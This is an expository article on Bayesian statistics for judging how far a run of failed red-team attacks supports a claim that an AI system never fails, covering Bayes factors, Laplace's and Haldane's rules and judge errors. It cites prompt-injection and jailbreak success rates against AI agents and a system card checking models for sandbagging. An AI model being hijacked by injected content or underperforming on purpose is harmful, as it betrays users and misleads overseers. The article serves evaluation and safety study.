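# Bayesian testing of a zero-failure claim from finite red-team trials

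## What a zero-failure claim says, and what the trials record

Bayesian testing of a zero-failure claim is a method for calculating how strongly a run of unsuccessful attacks on an AI system supports the hypothesis that the system never fails in the way the attackers intended. The attacks come from red-team testing, in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system do something its developer has ruled out, such as helping to build a weapon or sending a user's private files to a stranger. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to American war games that pitted "blue teams" against enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity specialists then used it for staged break-ins, and AI developers adopted it from them for a looser practice. Testers typically get a description of the forbidden behaviour and prompt the model repeatedly, changing strategy as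 they go. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop acknowledged that the field had no best practices for this.

A trial is one attempt to make the system fail, scored as a failure or not. Suppose a red team runs 300 trials and records no failures. People can agree on this record and still disagree about what follows from it, partly because "no failures" is ambiguous.

### Four claims in one phrase

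The weakest claim is that the testers saw no failure. It describes only past trials, so later failures can't make it false. Developers often make such claims without giving the number of trials. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, reports that the company's monitoring of internal use found no overtly malicious actions and no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests).

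A stronger claim sets an upper limit on the failure rate θ, the probability that a trial of a stated kind ends in failure. "Fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeds" is such a claim. 300 trials without a failure are evidence for it, because a system that failed once in a hundred attempts would usually have failed at least once by then.

The zero-failure claim is that θ is exactly 0. One failure in a million trials would make it false. It covers every trial anyone might ever run, but only those with the same attack procedure, scoring and kind of prompts as the 300.

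Without that restriction, the claim is that no attack of any kind, by anyone, can succeed. A clean record is almost no evidence for this. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the hypothesis that some procedure could draw a harmful output from a model with the hypothesis that none could, and finds that when failures are rare, a clean record is nearly as probable under either, however many trials it contains. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. After some 6,000 attempts to hijack an AI agent failed in a public challenge, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) likewise cautioned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

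In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents in a competition, and more than 62,000 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Roughly 97% of the attacks failed, but at least one succeeded against every system.

### What a failure rate is a rate of

Kaur rejects talk of "the model's failure rate" as if it were a property of the model alone, like the boiling point of a liquid. The number that an evaluation produces also depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (who the attacker is and what they can do) and how the testers sampled their trials. Changing any of these changes the number, even if the model stays the same.

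Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the fullest treatment of this point in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates, where a rate is the fraction of attacks that a judge scores as successful. They argue that an observed rate is an estimate, so testers must be able to say what it estimates. This requires success criteria, a distribution of attack goals (in practice, a population of harmful requests), the conditions under which the attacker works, and a rule for aggregating several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure. Two rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate are comparable and the testers measured those quantities validly. All of this applies to a clean record, which is an attack success rate of zero.

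The way a study aggregates responses can affect its reported success rate more than anything else does. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own method against Meta's Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival. The rival method got one response per request, while Huang and colleagues' method drew 392 and needed only one to succeed. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no trick for getting round the model's training, to the smaller Llama 2 7B. They drew 50 responses to each request at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The researchers who wrote those requests had reported 31% for the same model from one response each.

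A report of "300 trials" is incomplete unless it names the unit. The trials might be 300 responses to one prompt, one response to each of 300 prompts, or 300 campaigns, where a campaign is a whole attack in which each attempt may build on earlier ones. Each unit has its own θ. A system that gets through 300 campaigns of 392 responses each without a failure has passed a far harder test than one that gives 300 acceptable responses.

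The scoring rule matters just as much. SecurityWeek reported a dispute over whether a researcher had broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Those remaining outputs may well count as failures if "failure" means any answer on a forbidden subject, but by Anthropic's account they do not if it means an answer that gives real help towards doing harm.

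Even with an agreed rule, the judge that applies it makes mistakes, and most large tests use a program as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = (share of real failures the judge catches) × θ + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − θ).

A judge that catches 80% of real failures and raises no false alarms turns a true failure rate of 1% into a measured 0.8%, which makes a clean record more likely. But a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would probably report at least one failure in 300 trials of a system that never failed.

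Prompts can also be too weak to test anything. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published set. They found that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Under a scoring rule that follows the policy, a trial with either harmless prompt cannot end in failure, but it still adds to the count of clean trials.

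The attack route can matter even more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that an automated attacker typed directly into the chat. For prompt injections hidden in content that the model processed as an agent, such as a web page or an email, the attacks' average success rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high.

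### Two published zeros

The Opus 5 card, from July 2026, reports a result that almost exactly matches the running example. Anthropic gave the model 300 election-related requests that violate its usage policy, and the model declined every one, with and without the standard instructions that Anthropic supplies on its own website. Anthropic counted responses to single requests, modelled on patterns from real use. The requests were at most weak attacks, since nobody reworded one after a refusal. There may also have been more than 300 responses, because the model's refusal rate on a companion set of 300 harmless requests was 0.17%, or 1 in 600, which suggests at least two responses to each prompt there.

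This zero is sensitive to small changes in the test. Claude Fable 5 had a perfect score on the same harmful requests with the website's instructions and 99.33% without them. Anthropic also ran twelve election scenarios ten times each, as conversations in which a simulated user gradually escalated. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of these 120 conversations. "Appropriate" may be a stricter standard than "harmless", so some of the gap could come from the scoring. Still, the model, subject and usage policy were the same in both tests, and a reader could not have predicted the 91% from the 0 in 300 alone.

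The other zero-failure result concerns prompt injection against an agent that uses a web browser. Anthropic built 129 test environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers and allowed ten attempts in each, for a total of 1,290. No attempt succeeded with "auto mode", a set of safeguards that flags suspicious content and blocks dangerous actions. With no safeguards, and with the model reasoning before it acted, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments. The zero is therefore a result for the model and its safeguards together. It is zero out of 1,290 if each attempt counts as a trial, or zero out of 129 if each environment does, and attempts in the same environment are hardly independent.

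A previous zero of this kind did not last. VentureBeat, drawing on Anthropic's May 2026 card, reported that the previous model, Opus 4.8, had no successful attempts against it across all 129 environments with safeguards on and extended reasoning off. The July card lists one successful attempt against the same model with auto mode. The two set-ups may have differed, so the July result is not a strict replication.

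Press coverage also broadened the claim. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* correctly reports the figure of zero percent across 129 scenarios, but its title comes close to a claim about attacks in general.

A coding test in the same card included 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios, with no added safeguards. When the model reasoned first, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the successes were spread across 13 scenarios. A team that happened to test only the other 27 would have reported 5,400 attempts and no failures, although there were dozens of failures in the full test.

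### The probability of a clean record

Suppose now that the unit, the procedure, the scoring and the prompts are all settled, and that the trials are independent: once θ is fixed, the outcome of one trial tells you nothing about the outcome of another. Each trial then passes with probability 1 − θ, and the probability that n trials in a row pass is

P(0 failures in n trials) = (1 − θ)^n.

For 300 trials the formula gives:

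| Failure rate θ | Probability of 0 failures in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 |
| 0.005 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.74 |
| 0.0001 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1 |

A system that failed on average once in twenty trials would almost never produce this record. One that failed once in a hundred would produce it about 5% of the time, and Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are just enough to bring the chance of wrongly certifying such a system below 5%. But a system that failed once in a thousand trials would produce it about three times in four. The value of θ that best fits the data is 0, but very small values fit almost as well.

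If GPT-5.6 Sol's average failure rate of 0.05% on direct attacks held on every trial, 300 attacks would produce no failures about 86% of the time. At its 3.77% rate on indirect attacks, 300 attacks would produce no failures about once in 100,000 times. A clean record is also more likely when the judge misses failures. If it misses one in five, a system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 9% chance of a clean record over 300 trials, instead of 4.9%.

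### From the record to the odds

Each of these figures is the probability of the data under an assumed rate, so none of them is the probability that θ is 0. The red team wants to infer the rate from the data. Bayes' theorem allows this, and its simplest form for two rival hypotheses uses odds.

Let H0 be the zero-failure claim, θ = 0. Statisticians call a hypothesis like this a sharp null, because it fixes a parameter at a single value. Let H1 be the alternative, that θ is above 0, together with a probability distribution over how far above. Then

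P(H0 | data) / P(H1 | data) = [P(H0) / P(H1)] × [P(data | H0) / P(data | H1)].

The left side is the posterior odds on H0, after seeing the data, and the first bracket on the right is the prior odds, before seeing them. The second bracket is the Bayes factor, BF01, which is how many times more probable the data are if H0 is true than if H1 is true. A Bayes factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

When none of the n trials produces a failure, the numerator of the Bayes factor is 1, because a system that never fails always produces a clean record. The denominator is (1 − θ)^n, averaged over the failure rates θ that H1 allows.

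In the simplest useful example, the alternative hypothesis has a single failure rate. Suppose the team thinks that the system either never fails or fails on exactly 1% of trials, and gives the zero-failure claim a prior probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The 300 clean trials have probability 1 under H0 and 0.049 under H1, so BF01 is 1/0.049, or about 20.4. Multiplying the prior odds by 20.4 gives posterior odds of about 5.1 to 1, which raises the probability of the zero-failure claim from 20% to 84%.

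If the rival failure rate is 0.1% instead of 1% and nothing else changes, the Bayes factor falls to 1.35, and the team's probability for the zero-failure claim rises from 20% to 25%.

Kaur gets a similarly small number by comparing a failure rate of 0.05%, rather than zero, with one of 0.1%. Kaur's ratio is inverted, with the riskier hypothesis in the numerator. For 520 clean prompts it is 0.77, which favours the safer hypothesis by a factor of 1.3. Kaur considers this barely distinguishable from no evidence.

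At the other extreme, an alternative that spreads its probability evenly over every failure rate from 0 to 1 gives a Bayes factor of n + 1, or 301 for this record. The factor is so large because this alternative assigns nearly all its probability to high failure rates, which would have produced failures in 300 trials.

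## The Bayes factor for a rate of exactly zero

The factor of 301 comes from a short calculation. A clean record has probability 1 under H0, so only its probability under H1 needs working out. For the uniform alternative, in which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, that is

P(clean record | H1) = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^n dθ = 1/(n + 1).

We can show this without calculus. We draw θ at random between 0 and 1, then draw one more number the same way for each of the n trials, and count a trial as a failure if its number falls below θ. Each trial then fails with probability θ. The record is clean exactly when θ is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability of a clean record is 1/(n + 1).

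Dividing the two probabilities gives

BF01 = 1 ÷ 1/(n + 1) = n + 1.

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, attribute the size of the Bayes factor to how specific each hypothesis's predictions are. H0 allows only zero failures. The uniform alternative assigns probability 1/301 to each possible number of failures in 300 trials, including the zero that was observed.

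Most of this evidence comes from the early trials. The first clean trial doubles the Bayes factor, the second multiplies it by 3/2, and the 300th multiplies it by 301/300, an increase of a third of one percent. The first 16 trials bring the factor to 17, and the remaining 284 multiply it by just under 18.

To get a posterior probability, the team has to supply a prior. If k is the prior probability of the zero-failure claim, the posterior after n clean trials is (n + 1)k/(nk + 1). For 300 trials:

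| Prior probability of H0 | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 301 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 1/10 | 1 to 9 | 33 to 1 | 97.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1 to 999 | 0.30 to 1 | 23.2% |

Someone who starts with a one-in-a-thousand probability that the rate is exactly zero needs 998 clean trials to reach even odds. All three rows depend on the uniform alternative, and an alternative concentrated near zero would give much lower figures.

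### Laplace's rule and the missing law

The test grew out of a much older problem: how far repeated observation can support a law without exceptions. In 1774 Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every value of an unknown rate was equally likely and asked what to expect next. In red-team terms, the probability that trial n + 1 is clean, given that the first n were, is the probability of n + 1 clean trials divided by the probability of n:

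P(next trial clean) = [1/(n + 2)] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Under it, the chance of a failure on the next trial after 300 clean ones is 1 in 302.

Laplace used the sunrise as his example. Taking recorded history as 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. Later writers ridiculed him for this, but Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that they usually left out his next sentence, which says that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs days and seasons. Laplace meant the rule for a person who knows only that the event keeps happening.

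By the same reasoning, the probability that the next z trials are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1). After 300 clean trials, the next 301 have only a 50% chance of all being clean, and the next 10,000 have a 2.9% chance. This probability approaches zero as z grows, so under Laplace's analysis the claim that the system never fails has a probability of exactly zero, before the trials and after any number of them. This is because a uniform prior gives zero probability to any single value of θ, including θ = 0, and no Bayes factor can raise a prior probability of zero. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* describes this seemingly neutral prior as "a denial without evidence that a general law is ever true".

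Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, had already seen this in 1847. He calculated that if 100 instances have all agreed and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing. He defended the resulting probability of agreement as a minimum that other knowledge could raise.

The philosopher C. D. Broad (1918), in *On the Relation Between Induction and Probability*, considered a bag of n counters in which every number of white counters, from none to n, is equally likely. If someone draws m counters without replacement and all are white, the probability that the whole bag is white is (m + 1)/(n + 1). Two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had worked on the same problem in 1799, as Zabell records, but Broad applied the result to laws of nature. For a law such as "all crows are black", n is the number of all crows past, present and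 future, so the probability of the law is "vanishingly small".

Broad's version applies to a red team with a fixed list of prompts. Suppose the list has 10,000 prompts, each of which either always or never produces a failure, and the team tests 300 at random and finds no failures. On Broad's assumptions, the probability that the whole list is safe is 301/10,001, or 3%. To reach 95%, the team would have to test 9,500 of the prompts.

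Even that assumes a fair selection. Broad imagined a bag with a rigid partition that the hand could not reach past, and proved that an unfair selection can only lower the probability of the law. Attacks that a red team cannot try are like the items behind that partition.

### A prior probability for the law itself

In December 1919, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys replied to Broad in *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability*. They accepted his main point but argued that people rarely have grounds for his starting assumption that every composition of a bag is equally likely. Similar things tend to occur together, so bags that are all one colour deserve more prior probability than mixed ones. Nor does anyone think a bag is as likely to contain only green balls as to contain no green balls. For a law that holds in every instance, however, they held that experience alone was not enough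 and that "some further datum is required".

According to Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, Wrinch and Jeffreys in 1921 gave the law its own prior probability, which does not shrink as the population grows. They also derived the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Jeffreys later described Broad's result as "preposterous" and said that it had started their work. In the preface to his *Theory of Probability*, however, he called Broad a "brilliant exception" among philosophers who had followed Bayes and Laplace without examining the consequences.

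The biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned the idea into a usable calculation in a 1932 paper, using an example from genetics. The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes with probability 11/12. If they do, exactly half of the offspring should show a new combination of the two traits. If the genes share a chromosome, the proportion can be anything from 0 to one half. Haldane therefore put a prior probability of 11/12 on exactly 0.5 and spread the remaining 1/12 evenly below it. He then supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings, or 40%, showed new combinations. This result cut the probability of exactly 0.5 from 92% to 2.8%.

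This prior combines a point mass, a positive probability on one exact value, with a continuous distribution over the others. In the primula case, the size of the point mass came from counting chromosomes. Haldane then moved the point mass to zero for samples in which the property never appears. He obtained (n + 1)k/(nk + 1) as the posterior probability that the rate is exactly zero, where n is the sample size and k is the size of the point mass. He noted that this probability tends to 1 as n grows, for any k above zero. His examples were the absence of any even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and the absence of hydrogen atoms with an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. Neither example had a comparable count from which to set k, and Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects that such a point mass is arbitrary.

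Jeffreys, who knew of Haldane's work, published his first tests of this kind in 1935, and they became the model for later Bayesian hypothesis testing. When asked in 1983 what his main contribution to statistics was, he named the idea of putting half the probability on a constant being 0 and spreading the other half over other values. The term "Bayes factor" came from the statistician I. J. Good, who said Alan Turing had simply called it the "factor".

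### Haldane's rule for the next trial

With a point mass at zero, the forecast for the next trial changes as well. For it to fail, the zero-failure claim must be false and the system must then fail on that particular trial. If the prior probability of the claim is 1/2, the first condition has probability 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials. Given that the claim is false, Laplace's rule applies and the second condition also has probability 1/(n + 2). Multiplying them gives

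P(next trial fails) = 1/(n + 2)²,

or, in the form that Wagenmakers and colleagues call Haldane's rule of succession,

P(next trial clean) = (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 3)/(n + 2).

The chance of an exception falls roughly as 1/n² because each clean trial both makes H0 more probable and pushes the expected failure rate under H1 towards zero. Laplace's analysis includes only the second effect, so its chance of an exception falls as 1/n.

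For other priors, the chance that the next trial fails is (1 − k)/[(n + 2)(nk + 1)]. Haldane's paper has 1 in place of 1 − k in the numerator, which Wagenmakers and colleagues put down to a probable typographical error. At k = 1/2 the mistake doubles the answer. The corrected formula gives, after 300 clean trials:

| Prior probability of H0 | Chance that the next trial fails |
|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 302 |
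| 1/1000 | 1 in 393 |
| 1/10 | 1 in 10,402 |
| 1/2 | 1 in 91,204 |

A person who gives the zero-failure claim a prior probability of one in a thousand ends up with an estimate close to Laplace's. The estimate falls as 1/n² only when nk is well above 1, which for this person takes several thousand trials.

The last row combines a 1-in-302 chance that the system can fail at all with an average failure rate of about 1 in 302 if it can, so it is easy to misread as a failure rate. Over ten million uses, the expected number of failures is 110, but on these assumptions there would most likely be none, and otherwise about 33,000 on average. The chance that the next 10,000 trials are all clean is 99.7%, compared with 2.9% under Laplace's rule. Nearly all of the difference comes from the prior probability of 1/2.

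### One confirmed failure

A single real failure rules out a rate of exactly zero. If θ is exactly 0, a record with one failure in 300 trials has probability 0. Under the uniform alternative, it has probability 1/301, the same as a clean record. The Bayes factor is therefore 0, and so is the posterior probability of H0 for any prior probability below 1. Even ten thousand clean trials, before or after the failure, would not change this, provided the system and the kind of trial stay the same.

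Haldane's hydrogen example was contradicted in this way. He read his paper in Cambridge on 7 December 1931, and within weeks Harold Urey and colleagues announced the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.01.

A single failure refutes a rate of exactly zero but is compatible with a low one. Suppose that a failure follows 300 clean trials and that the prior probability of H0 was 1/2. Before the failure, the chance that the next trial would fail was 1 in 91,204. The failure rules out H0, so Laplace's general rule now applies, and r failures in m trials give a chance of (r + 1)/(m + 2) that the next trial will fail. With one failure in 301 trials, this is 2/303, or about 1 in 150. The failure has therefore raised the chance by a factor of about 600, although a claim such as "fewer than one attempt in fifty succeeds" would still look well supported.

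Costa discusses a rival method that uses "confidence" in place of probability. It assigns a law full confidence after any unbroken run of successes and none after the first exception, so it reacts to a failure as sharply as the Bayes factor does. But its confidence is the same after one clean trial as after 300, while the Bayes factor rises from 2 to 301.

Here θ is the probability of failure on each trial. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that the argument does not hold if θ is a long-run frequency instead. A system that failed ten times and then never again would have a long-run failure frequency of exactly 0. So would one that failed infinitely often, as long as its failures became rarer over time, as primes do among larger numbers. A long-run frequency of zero therefore does not rule out failures, and is a weaker guarantee than most people would want.

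### When the judge raises false alarms

The calculation so far assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe a red-teaming tool that reported many successful attacks. Most were refusals that the judge counted as successes because it matched the harmful phrase they quoted from the request.

Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the probability that it flags an acceptable output, and suppose for now that it catches every real failure. Take f = 0.001 and a record of 300 trials with one flagged output. If H0 is true, the flag must be a false alarm, and the probability of exactly one is

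P(one flag | H0) = n f (1 − f)^(n−1) = 300 × 0.001 × 0.999^299 = 0.222.

If H1 is true, the flag may be a real failure or a false alarm. A trial draws a flag with probability θ + (1 − θ)f and escapes one with probability (1 − θ)(1 − f). Averaging over the uniform distribution for θ gives

P(one flag | H1) = (1 − f)^(n−1) × [1/(n + 1) + nf/(n + 1)] = 0.741 × 1.3/301 = 0.0032.

The first term in the square brackets comes from a real failure and the second from a false alarm. In the ratio, (1 − f)^(n−1) cancels:

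BF01 = (n + 1) × nf/(1 + nf) = 301 × 0.3/1.3 ≈ 69.5.

So a record with one flag still favours zero by a factor of about 70. The judge would produce exactly one false alarm in 22% of such tests of a perfect system, while the uniform alternative mostly predicts far more than one flag. Further flags use up the remaining evidence quickly:

| Flagged outputs in 300 trials | BF01 when f = 0.001 |
|---|---|
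| 0 | 301 |
| 1 | 69.5 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.07 |

Three flags leave the odds where they started, and four favour the alternative by about 14 to 1.

Somebody should read the flagged output. If it is a real failure, the Bayes factor drops to 0. If it is a false alarm, all 300 trials were clean and the Bayes factor returns to 301. The figure of 69.5 describes the evidence before anyone has read the output, and there is little reason to publish it when a few minutes of reading could replace it.

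Reading every flag takes a long time when there are many. Noumi and colleagues estimate that the default judges in most red-teaming tools, which look for telltale phrases, have a false-positive rate of roughly 0.3 and catch about 90% of real failures. Such a judge would flag around 90 outputs in 300 trials of a system that never fails. With exactly 90 flags, and both error rates known, the Bayes factor is still about 18 in favour of zero. But this result depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate, f. If f were actually 0.25, a system that failed on one trial in thirteen would also produce about 90 flags.

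Noumi and colleagues recommend sending flagged outputs to a second judge. If the second has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and errs independently of the first, the pair has a rate of 0.03, which still means nine false alarms in 300 trials. If both judges are built on the same model, they tend to make the same mistakes, and the second adds little. A second judge also discards some real failures. In Noumi and colleagues' example, it catches 85% of the failures that the first flags, so the pair catches only about 77% of all failures.

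### When the judge misses failures

Now let s be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a real failure, and suppose it raises no false alarms. A trial now produces a flag only if the system fails and the judge notices, which has probability sθ. The probability of a record with no flags changes from (1 − θ)^n to

P(no flags in n trials) = (1 − sθ)^n.

Under H0 this is still 1, because there are no failures to miss. Under the uniform alternative the average is [1 − (1 − s)^(n+1)]/[s(n + 1)]. Unless s is tiny, the top of that fraction is almost exactly 1, so

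BF01 ≈ s(n + 1).

A judge that catches 80% of failures lowers the Bayes factor from 301 to 241, and one that catches 10% lowers it to 30. A judge that catches nothing gives a Bayes factor of 1, since its reports would be the same whatever the system did. The loss is proportionally larger against a single rival rate of 1%, where a judge that catches 80% of failures lowers the factor from 20.4 to 11.

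Deuterium is an extreme case of low sensitivity. It makes up about one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms in seawater, so chemists had handled vast numbers of deuterium atoms before anyone detected it. But chemical measurements of atomic weight average over a whole sample, and such a rare isotope barely changes the average.

For a judge that makes both kinds of error, with s = 0.8 and f = 0.001, one flag in 300 trials gives a Bayes factor of about 56, compared with 69.5 for a judge that misses no failures.

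These formulas assume that the judge is equally likely to miss any failure. Noumi and colleagues found a reason to doubt this in PyRIT, a widely used red-teaming tool. When its judge could not evaluate an attempt, for instance because the model's provider blocked the response or the call returned an error, the tool recorded the attack as unsuccessful. They expect such cases to be more common when an attack is working, since blocked, truncated and half-compliant responses are often the dangerous ones.

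The effect on a clean record can be large. Suppose that a judge passes 280 of 300 outputs and cannot score the other 20. Counting those 20 as clean gives a Bayes factor of 301, and leaving them out gives 281. If a real failure is ten times as likely as an acceptable output to be unscoreable, each of the 20 is some evidence of failure, and the factor becomes

BF01 = 1 ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^280 (1 + 9θ)^20 dθ ≈ 114.

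The Bayes factor would be 0 if only real failures could be unscoreable. Noumi and colleagues recommend reporting unscoreable outputs as a separate category, so that a reader would see 280 clean trials and 20 unknown ones instead of 300 clean trials.

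## How the choice of alternative changes the Bayes factor

The Bayes factor of 301 for 300 clean trials assumes a uniform prior on the failure rate under H1. That prior gives the failure rate a 90% chance of being above 10%, which few people would believe about a system they were about to test. Anyone who expects failures to be rare needs a different H1, and the Bayes factor can then fall almost to 1.

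### A formula for any alternative

Let π(θ) be the probability density that H1 places on each failure rate, so that the area under the curve between two rates is the probability that θ lies between them. H0 still gives a clean record probability 1, so

BF01 = 1 ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^n π(θ) dθ.

The integral is the average probability, under H1, of seeing no failures in n trials. Failure rates far below 1/n contribute nearly all of their prior probability to it, while rates far above 1/n contribute almost nothing because they would nearly always have produced a failure. At a rate of 1/n, the chance of seeing no failures is about 37%.

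If H1 places a share p of its probability on failure rates below 1 in 300, then 300 clean trials cannot give a Bayes factor above about 2.7/p in favor of the zero-failure claim, whatever the shape of the prior. For example, someone who thinks a fallible system is as likely as not to have a failure rate below 1 in 300 can get a Bayes factor of at most about 5.4.

Statisticians usually take π from the Beta family, which *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) calls a natural choice for an unknown rate. A Beta(a, b) density is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1) and has mean a/(a + b). The family is convenient because the data only change the two numbers: each failure adds 1 to a, and each clean trial adds 1 to b. For a clean record,

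BF01 = B(a, b)/B(a, b + n) = [(a + b)/b] × [(a + b + 1)/(b + 1)] × … × [(a + b + n − 1)/(b + n − 1)],

where B is the Beta function, the constant that makes the area under the density equal 1. Each bracket is the contribution of one trial. Before the first trial, H1 gives it a b/(a + b) chance of being clean and H0 gives it a chance of 1, so a clean result multiplies the odds by (a + b)/b. When a is 1, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

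BF01 = 1 + n/b.

Setting b = 1 gives the uniform alternative and a Bayes factor of n + 1. A larger b makes the alternative's predictions more like those of the zero-failure claim, as Wagenmakers and colleagues note for the equivalent formula.

Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, use a shortcut called the Savage–Dickey ratio, which divides the density at the tested value under H1 after the data by the density there before the data. For Beta(1, 1000), the density at zero is 1,000 before the trials and 1,300 after 300 clean ones, so the Bayes factor is 1.3. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, points out that changing a density at a single point doesn't change any probability, so the ratio needs a convention for the density's value there. The ratio also fails for alternatives whose density is infinite at zero, such as Beta(1/2,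 1/2), but the integral works for both this prior and Beta(1, 1000).

### One record, four Bayes factors

Here are four alternatives for the record of 0 failures in 300 trials:

| Alternative | Probability of a rate below 1 in 300 | Probability of a clean record | BF01 | Clean trials needed for a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.33% | 0.33% | 301 | 19 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 3.7% | 3.3% | 31 | 128 |
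| Log-uniform, from one in a million to 1 | 59% | 55% | 1.8 | about 407,000 |
| Beta(1, 1000) | 96% | 77% | 1.3 | 19,000 |

The uniform alternative places only 1/300 of its probability on failure rates below 1 in 300. The Jeffreys prior for a rate, Beta(1/2, 1/2), peaks at 0 and 1. The peak at 0 gives it eleven times as much probability below 1 in 300, and its Bayes factor is about a tenth of the uniform alternative's.

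The log-uniform alternative treats every tenfold range as equally likely, so a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 is as probable as one between 10% and 100%. Three and a half of its six tenfold ranges lie below 1 in 300. A clean record is therefore more likely than not even if this alternative is true, so observing one is only weak evidence for H0.

Beta(1, 1000) has a mean failure rate of about one in a thousand. About 96% of its probability lies below 1 in 300, but a clean record over 300 trials has a probability of only 77%, because many of the rates below that line are still high enough to produce an occasional failure. Someone who began with the uniform alternative would hold this same distribution after 999 clean trials. The next 300 clean trials would multiply their total Bayes factor by 1.3, from 1,000 to 1,300.

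With even prior odds, the first alternative leads to a 99.7% probability that the rate is exactly zero, and the last leads to 57%. The ranking of the alternatives at 300 trials also doesn't hold for longer records. Beta(1, 1000) has only 1% of its probability below a rate of one in 100,000, so it gives 19,000 clean trials a 5% chance. The log-uniform alternative has a sixth of its probability below that rate and gives the same record a chance of about 25%.

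### The least favourable alternative

For any record, the least favourable alternative is the H1 that makes the evidence for H0 as weak as possible. If H1 names a single failure rate, 300 clean trials give a Bayes factor of 1.03 against a rate of one in 10,000 and 1.0003 against a rate of one in a million. Moving the rate closer to zero brings the factor arbitrarily close to 1, but never below it, because a clean record is most probable when the rate is zero.

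More trials don't remove the difficulty. A billion clean trials give a factor of only 1.001 against a rate of one in a trillion.

A clean record therefore never counts against the zero-failure claim, but it isn't enough on its own to require belief in the claim. Someone who gives the claim a 20% chance and puts the other 80% on a failure rate of one in a million should raise that 20% only to 20.005% after 300 clean trials. To become much more confident, they would need a reason from outside the record to think that a rate of one in a million is implausible.

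### The Jeffreys–Lindley and Bartlett problems

Diffuse alternatives have caused trouble in Bayesian testing since the 1930s. The standard example is a measurement with normally distributed errors, where H0 gives the measured quantity one exact value and H1 spreads its probability over a range of width τ around that value. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives the Bayes factor for a wide alternative as

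BF01 ≈ (τ/σₙ) × exp(−z²/2).

Here σₙ is the measurement's uncertainty, which shrinks as 1/√n, and z is the distance between the measurement and H0's value in units of σₙ. The exponential compares H0's fit with that of the best-fitting value. The ratio τ/σₙ is a penalty on H1 because its probability is spread over values that the data rule out.

If z stays at 1.96 while n grows, a conventional significance test rejects H0 at the 5% level every time, because its p-value, the probability under H0 of a result at least this extreme, depends only on z. But the Bayes factor in favour of H0 rises with √n. In Robert's version, it reaches 19 at 16,818 observations, so a Bayesian who began with even odds is 95% sure of a hypothesis that the significance test rejects. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957, though Wagenmakers and Ly show that Jeffreys had derived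 it by 1935 and returned to it repeatedly.

*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues, 2017) discusses an experiment in which a person with alleged psychokinetic powers was asked to influence a random event generator. The experimenters counted 52,263,470 successes in 104,490,000 trials, or 50.018%. The p-value is about 0.0003, yet with a Beta(1/2, 1/2) alternative the Bayes factor is about 19 in favour of pure chance. If the alternative had instead fixed the success rate at 50.018% in advance, the Bayes factor would have been nearly 700 against chance.

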